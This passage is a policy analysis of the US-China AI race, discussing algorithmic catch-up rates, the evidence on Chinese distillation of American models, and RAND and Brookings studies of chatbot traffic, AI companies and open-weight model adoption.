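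Fast algorithmic progress also shortens the lead that a given number of extra chips can buy. Suppose an American lab trains a model with ten times the compute available to a Chinese rival, and both have the same methods. The rival catches up with that model once algorithms have become ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, this takes:

log 10 / log *g* years

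At the threefold rate that Allen cited, the answer is about two years, which is close to his upper limit for the American lead. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the rate at about sixfold, which gives 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, which gives seven to ten months.

The actual lag is three to eight months by most measurements. Algorithms may be improving at the faster rates, or the largest Chinese training runs may be more than a tenth the size of the American ones. Chinese developers may also be learning directly from American models.

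### How much copying can explain

Remler and Ben Hayum examine that last possibility in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique that American companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Remler and Hayum are concerned with Chinese developers that collect the outputs of American models on a large scale without permission and train on them.

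Allen had already called the evidence against DeepSeek "quite strong", because its early models often answered that they were ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since a model can learn to give that answer from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

Remler and Hayum had more evidence to draw on. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Senate testimony in April 2026, the policy researcher Helen Toner said that they had used more than 24,000 accounts and that the US companies regarded such activity as a breach of their terms of service. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the volume of the exchanges at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens.

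Remler and Hayum write that if the companies split the total evenly, each one's share would exceed R1's set by "orders of magnitude". An even split gives each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's set, or about one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of material, though fine-tuning examples are a small part of what a model learns from. The count also comes from Anthropic, a competitor, which decided for itself which exchanges were distillation attempts.

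The volume of copying doesn't show how much it improved the models. Remler and Hayum argue that firms in such a competitive market would not copy unless it helped, which is reasonable but leaves the size of the improvement unknown. They acknowledge that measuring it would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require inputs that outsiders don't have.

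Test scores cannot settle the matter either. Chinese models come close to American ones on software repair but fall behind on abstract puzzles. Remler and Hayum point out that this could mean Chinese developers copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or spent scarce resources on the skills that earn money. Practice on well-known public tests would produce much the same pattern.

Distillation clearly doesn't explain all of China's progress. A developer can use another model's answers to teach its own model the same skill, but those answers don't reveal how to design an efficient model or work around slow links between chips. Copying also requires hardware. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes Anthropic's own report that distillation at scale takes substantial compute. Distillation probably helps explain why the lag is short, especially in coding and reasoning, but it does little to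 discredit the methods in DeepSeek's papers.

If China falls further behind now that American companies are better at blocking distillation, copying will look more important in retrospect. But Washington also restricted Chinese access to chips abroad in November 2026, so analysts will struggle to separate the effects of the two changes.

In *Red Lines*, Remler describes a Chinese lag of 3 to 12 months as "sustained by adversarial distillation". Remler's paper with Hayum, published the same month, does not support so firm a claim. Coefficient Giving, which has a link to Anthropic, funded *Red Lines*.

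Remler is less concerned with the lag than with what Chinese models can do, and wants governments to judge them by that rather than by their rank. A Chinese model that could run a cyberattack by itself would endanger the United States no matter how good the best American model was. Remler also thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Judging models by capability doesn't distinguish what Chinese developers invented from what they copied, so *Red Lines* is of limited use for judging originality. It does reject the idea that Chinese companies only build applications, and credits seven leading developers with "genuinely sophisticated systems".

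The evidence for the risks is uneven. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, while human experts averaged 22.6%, but the leading studies of AI and biological weapons left out Chinese models. On software, Remler first reports that the best Chinese models solve about half the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, then cites the same scores as evidence that they can handle three-quarters.

The forecast about hacking has held up better. In early 2026, Chinese models could help with separate parts of an attack but needed human guidance for complex ones, and Remler expected them to get past that limit within the year. Kimi K3 got about halfway through the government testers' simulated attack in July, so it can do much more than isolated tasks but is still far from reliably carrying out a full attack.

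## Use and deployment: RAND and Brookings

ITIF and CSIS examined papers and chips. Data on use measure something different, because a model can win users whether its developer invented its methods or copied them. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) gives four reasons to study use. A large user base brings in revenue for further research and supplies data for training later models. It also gives a country influence abroad, and Americans who choose American models expose less of their data to foreign governments. Only the first two reasons concern innovation, and they relate to future work rather than the originality of the models people use now.

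### Visits to chatbot websites

Wang and Siler-Evans counted monthly visits from 135 countries to seven American and 13 Chinese chatbot services between April 2024 and August 2025. To qualify, a service needed more than a million visits a month, backing from a major company and a model in the top 100 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share and rank models. The counts come from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a sample of devices around the world. Similarweb keeps its sampling method secret, so RAND couldn't check it for bias.

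In December 2024 the Chinese services received 136 million visits, about 3% of the total. In February, the month after DeepSeek released R1, they received 763 million, or 13%. By August their share had dropped to about 6%, and US services had about 93% of the 8.2 billion visits.

American growth alone would have cut the Chinese share to about 9%. The rest of the fall came from lost visits, as the Chinese total dropped to about 500 to 570 million. Wang and Siler-Evans report that the other Chinese services kept growing throughout 2025, so DeepSeek must have lost more visits than the group as a whole. Even so, Chinese services had about four times as many visits in August as before R1.

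The data probably miss a lot of chatbot use inside China. The 135 countries include China, but even if all 136 million visits came from there, that would be fewer than one visit for every ten people. Either very few Chinese people were using chatbots or, more likely, many were using phone apps, which the counts leave out.

The counts also leave out developers who reach a model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. Anthropic earned about 85% of its revenue that way. The counts exclude open-weight models that people run on their own machines as well, which RAND thinks understates the Chinese share. RAND's only figure for local use comes from a blog post, which it cites as showing rough parity between American and Chinese models, including R1. But RAND dates the post to May 2024, eight months before R1 came out, so either the date or the claim is wrong.

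Chinese services gained share in all 135 countries after R1, but the gains varied widely. Their share rose from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen and from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest were mostly in countries friendly to Washington. Wang and Siler-Evans also found that Chinese shares tended to be higher in poorer countries (the correlation with GDP per person was −0.25), and concluded that economic factors played an important role. "Important" seems too strong, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

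### Why people switched

Wang and Siler-Evans considered price, language support and diplomacy as explanations, and rejected all three.

In July 2025 Chinese companies typically charged between a sixth and a quarter of American prices for API use. But every major chatbot had a free version, and about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so RAND reasoned that few visitors saw the difference. This reasoning overlooks the limits that most American companies put on free use. Anthropic, for instance, allowed ten free queries every five hours. RAND lists no such limits for the Chinese services. Someone who reaches Claude's limit and switches to DeepSeek instead of paying is responding to price.

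The Chinese companies had largely caught up in the number of languages their models support. Alibaba's Qwen went from 26 languages to 119 in one generation, compared with 111 for Google's Gemini and 15 for Claude. These figures are the companies' own claims, and RAND found no standard test of how well models handle each language.

To measure diplomacy, the researchers collected announcements about AI cooperation from embassy websites. They found 401 from Chinese embassies and 304 from American ones. When they counted each announcement once for every country it covered, the totals were 1,257 for China and 473 for the United States. In these counts, a modest lecture counts as much as a large research agreement. RAND also doubts that embassies influence which chatbot someone uses at home.

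Wang and Siler-Evans settled on performance mostly by rejecting these other explanations. They argue that people stayed away from Chinese chatbots until DeepSeek performed close enough to the American ones. This is plausible and fits the timing, since the Chinese share peaked in February 2025, when R1 trailed the top US model by only five Arena points, and shrank as that gap widened again. But publicity peaked in the same weeks, and the figures would look much the same if millions of people tried R1 because it was in the news and then went back to ChatGPT. RAND didn't examine news coverage. It also didn't test its rejected explanations against the country data, for example by checking whether Chinese chatbots gained more where Chinese embassies were more active.

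Price probably matters more to developers who pay for usage than to casual users. On OpenRouter, where developers pay for each token, Chinese models handled about 16% of tokens in August 2025, well over twice their share of web visits. RAND treats the two figures as roughly consistent. Price could explain the difference, although OpenRouter also attracts people who prefer open models for other reasons.

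### What AI companies build

RAND's second study, *AI Development in the United States and China* (August 2026), looks at developers instead of users. It examines a worry in Washington that American companies have staked too much on ever larger language models built on the transformer. China, on this view, is also backing robots and unusual designs such as neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain. The researchers warn in the introduction, reproduced in Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026), that such an imbalance could hurt the United States if larger models stop bringing major improvements.

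Huxiu's *美智库* (2026), an abridged translation on a Chinese business news site, describes the method. The researchers drew 26,629 candidate companies from a database of people's careers, records of papers and patents, and lists of AI companies. They kept only for-profit companies based in the United States or China with direct evidence of developing AI themselves, such as a named model or a technical paper. That left 743 American companies and 438 Chinese ones.

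AI did most of the sorting. According to a later Huxiu commentary, *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), the researchers told the screening model to reject a company if the model's reasoning contained words like "might" or "seems". Search agents, running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then made about 30 searches per company to fill in its characteristics. To check the results, people classified 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing the AI's answers, and the researchers dropped every variable on which the people and the AI often disagreed.

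Agreement on the remaining variables exceeded 90%, but the test covered only 25 companies. A variable could pass with 23 matches, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 74% to 99%. A random sample of 25 would include only about nine Chinese companies, which are harder to classify. The evidence was mostly in English, and Chinese engineers are less likely to have public career profiles. Much Chinese AI work takes place inside state-owned companies, power grids, banks and telecoms operators that publish little about it. The rule against hedging words therefore probably removed more Chinese companies than American ones. The study leaves out universities and government laboratories.

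The table gives the share of each country's companies in several fields, with approximate numbers calculated from the rounded percentages. A company can appear in more than one row.

| Field or product | US companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% (450) | 26% (115) |
| Health and life sciences | 28% (210) | 17% (75) |
| Scientific research | 10% (75) | 5% (20) |
| Cybersecurity | 7% (50) | 3% (15) |
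| Manufacturing | 15% (110) | 30% (130) |
| Transport | 15% (110) | 26% (115) |
| Energy | 6% (45) | 12% (55) |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% (50) | 14% (60) |
| Ground and four-legged robots | 16% (120) | 24% (105) |
| Humanoid robots | 2% (15) | 12% (55) |

The percentages show a clear difference in emphasis, but because the American sample is 70% larger, the two countries have fairly similar numbers of companies in transport, energy and self-driving vehicles. Humanoid robots are the only field where China has several times as many. If the study missed many Chinese companies, China's numbers in industry could be well ahead. The count also ignores company size, so the carmaker BYD and a small start-up each count once.

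Ownership probably explains part of the pattern. About 57% of the Chinese companies belong to diversified groups, compared with 29% of the American ones, and a carmaker's AI team will naturally work on cars. About 16% of the Chinese companies build AI mainly for their own group's use, compared with 10% of the American ones.

About 19% of companies in each country develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others can adapt. That is about 140 American companies and 80 Chinese ones. Most of the rest train models for particular tasks or adapt existing ones.

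The researchers recorded transformers at 28% of the American companies and 27% of the Chinese ones, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, at 19% of both. However, they couldn't establish the type of model for 56% of the American companies and 68% of the Chinese ones, or the training method for 35% and 60%. If the percentages are shares of all companies, excluding the unknown cases gives the Chinese companies higher rates of both. Transformers then appear at 64% of the American companies and 84% of the Chinese ones, and reinforcement learning at 29% and 48%.

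Companies that publish their methods may not be typical, so the adjusted figures aren't necessarily better. But they show how much the similarity depends on companies RAND knows very little about. Companies in the two countries also use the techniques for different purposes. American companies mostly use reinforcement learning to make chatbots give answers people prefer, while Chinese companies mostly use it to control robots, vehicles and machinery.

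Neither set of percentages is evidence that Chinese companies are quietly betting on alternatives to the transformer. This eases the worry in Washington somewhat, though a study without universities could easily miss early work of this kind. The worry has more support when it comes to robots. RAND concludes, in Huxiu's account, that China's broader investment in physical machines would be a valuable hedge if stronger AI depends on robotics, and an expensive one if it doesn't. The study counts companies working on robots but doesn't assess how well the robots perform or who invented their designs.

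### Several races at once

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks a single ranking misses much of what China is trying to do. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that speeds up a wide range of industries and services, and that they are supporting everything from chips to applications. He said they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

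In *China is running multiple AI races*, a March 2026 Brookings article, Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones, in line with most measurements. But developers in China are also competing on efficiency and adoption, and in physical machines. Chan attributes this partly to government policy and partly to the constraints that Chinese companies face.

RAND's data support Chan to different degrees on each point. On efficiency, Chinese open-weight models in the second study cost about $1 to $2 per million tokens and scored 48 to 54 on an outside capability index. Closed American models cost $1 to $12 and scored 48 to 60. For many programming tasks, developers could get similar performance for a quarter or a fifth of the price.

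However, a low price does not prove that a model is cheap to run. Wang and Siler-Evans note that Chinese AI companies rely heavily on subsidies from the government and state-owned companies, and that American ones also sell at a loss. DeepSeek's technical papers are better evidence of efficiency than its prices.

Chinese AI services had a small share of web visits worldwide in 2025 but have done very well among developers on OpenRouter. Neither RAND study measures how much Chinese factories, hospitals or offices use AI, the kind of adoption Chinese policymakers care about most. China's position looks stronger in physical machines, at least by the number of companies working on humanoid robots.

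The claim about AGI describes policymakers, and companies can have other aims. DeepSeek, for example, has named AGI as its goal since its early days. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions but argues that this framing hides more basic questions. The word "race" is also in dispute. In June 2026, a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, discussed the two countries' differing strategies with Chan and R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official.

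Chan's approach is a useful corrective to rankings, since a developer short of chips may do its most original work on efficiency and still score lower on capability. But it also makes the overall argument hard to disprove, because with several races to choose from, an analyst can nearly always find one in which China is doing well.

### Open-weight models and originality

Much of China's success with developers comes from open-weight models. At the end of 2024, American models accounted for 85% to 90% of the tokens that OpenRouter's top seven models processed, and Chinese models for almost none. By April 2026, the two countries' shares were roughly equal. Six of the nine largest suppliers on the platform were Chinese by then, and all six released their best models as open weights, Huxiu reports.

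In RAND's sample, 15% of American companies and 17% of Chinese companies have released an open-weight model. Among the leading companies, only the Chinese ones release their best models with open weights.

OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate the shift. The company handles an unknown and perhaps small share of developers' model use worldwide, and its customers tend to be technically skilled and careful about cost. Companies can also buy access to Claude or GPT directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenRouter's figures would not include that use.

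AP (2026) reported in July that Chinese models were making inroads in the United States. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that companies across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of this use was hard to track. The report attributes the models' popularity to low cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier, and compares them with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone companies bought and later spent years removing.

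The comparison depends on users finding Chinese models hard to leave. RAND's traffic data suggest that chatbot users can leave easily, since the Chinese share halved within six months of its peak. Developers on OpenRouter have also moved both ways. The Chinese share there reached about 25% in the first half of 2025, fell after new American releases and then rose again. A company that has adapted a downloaded model and built it into its own products would have more trouble switching, but nobody can count this kind of use well.

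In the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) are more concerned with influence than with security. They see open models as a way for each government to shape the AI that other countries build on. They recommend more support for American open models, incentives for companies to adopt permissive licences and recalibrating export controls. The House report also calls for an American alternative.

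None of this shows how original the models are, because developers who want a cheap model that writes decent code have little reason to care who invented its methods. Of the three reasons the House report gives for the models' popularity, only performance concerns quality, and the report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

Popularity is also a poor guide to capability. In RAND's first study, Perplexity, a search service that relies partly on other companies' models, had more web visits than Claude, though few people would say it had the stronger model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, earned most of its money from developers, whom the web data leave out.

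Derivative models may come closer to measuring influence. Developers can adapt an open-weight model and publish the result. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, points to the many versions of Qwen on Hugging Face. Like a citation, a derivative shows that another developer found the work worth building on, and making one takes more effort than visiting a website. But people may choose Qwen for its convenient size or generous licence rather than for a new design. The measure also can't compare Qwen with the best American models, because those are closed.
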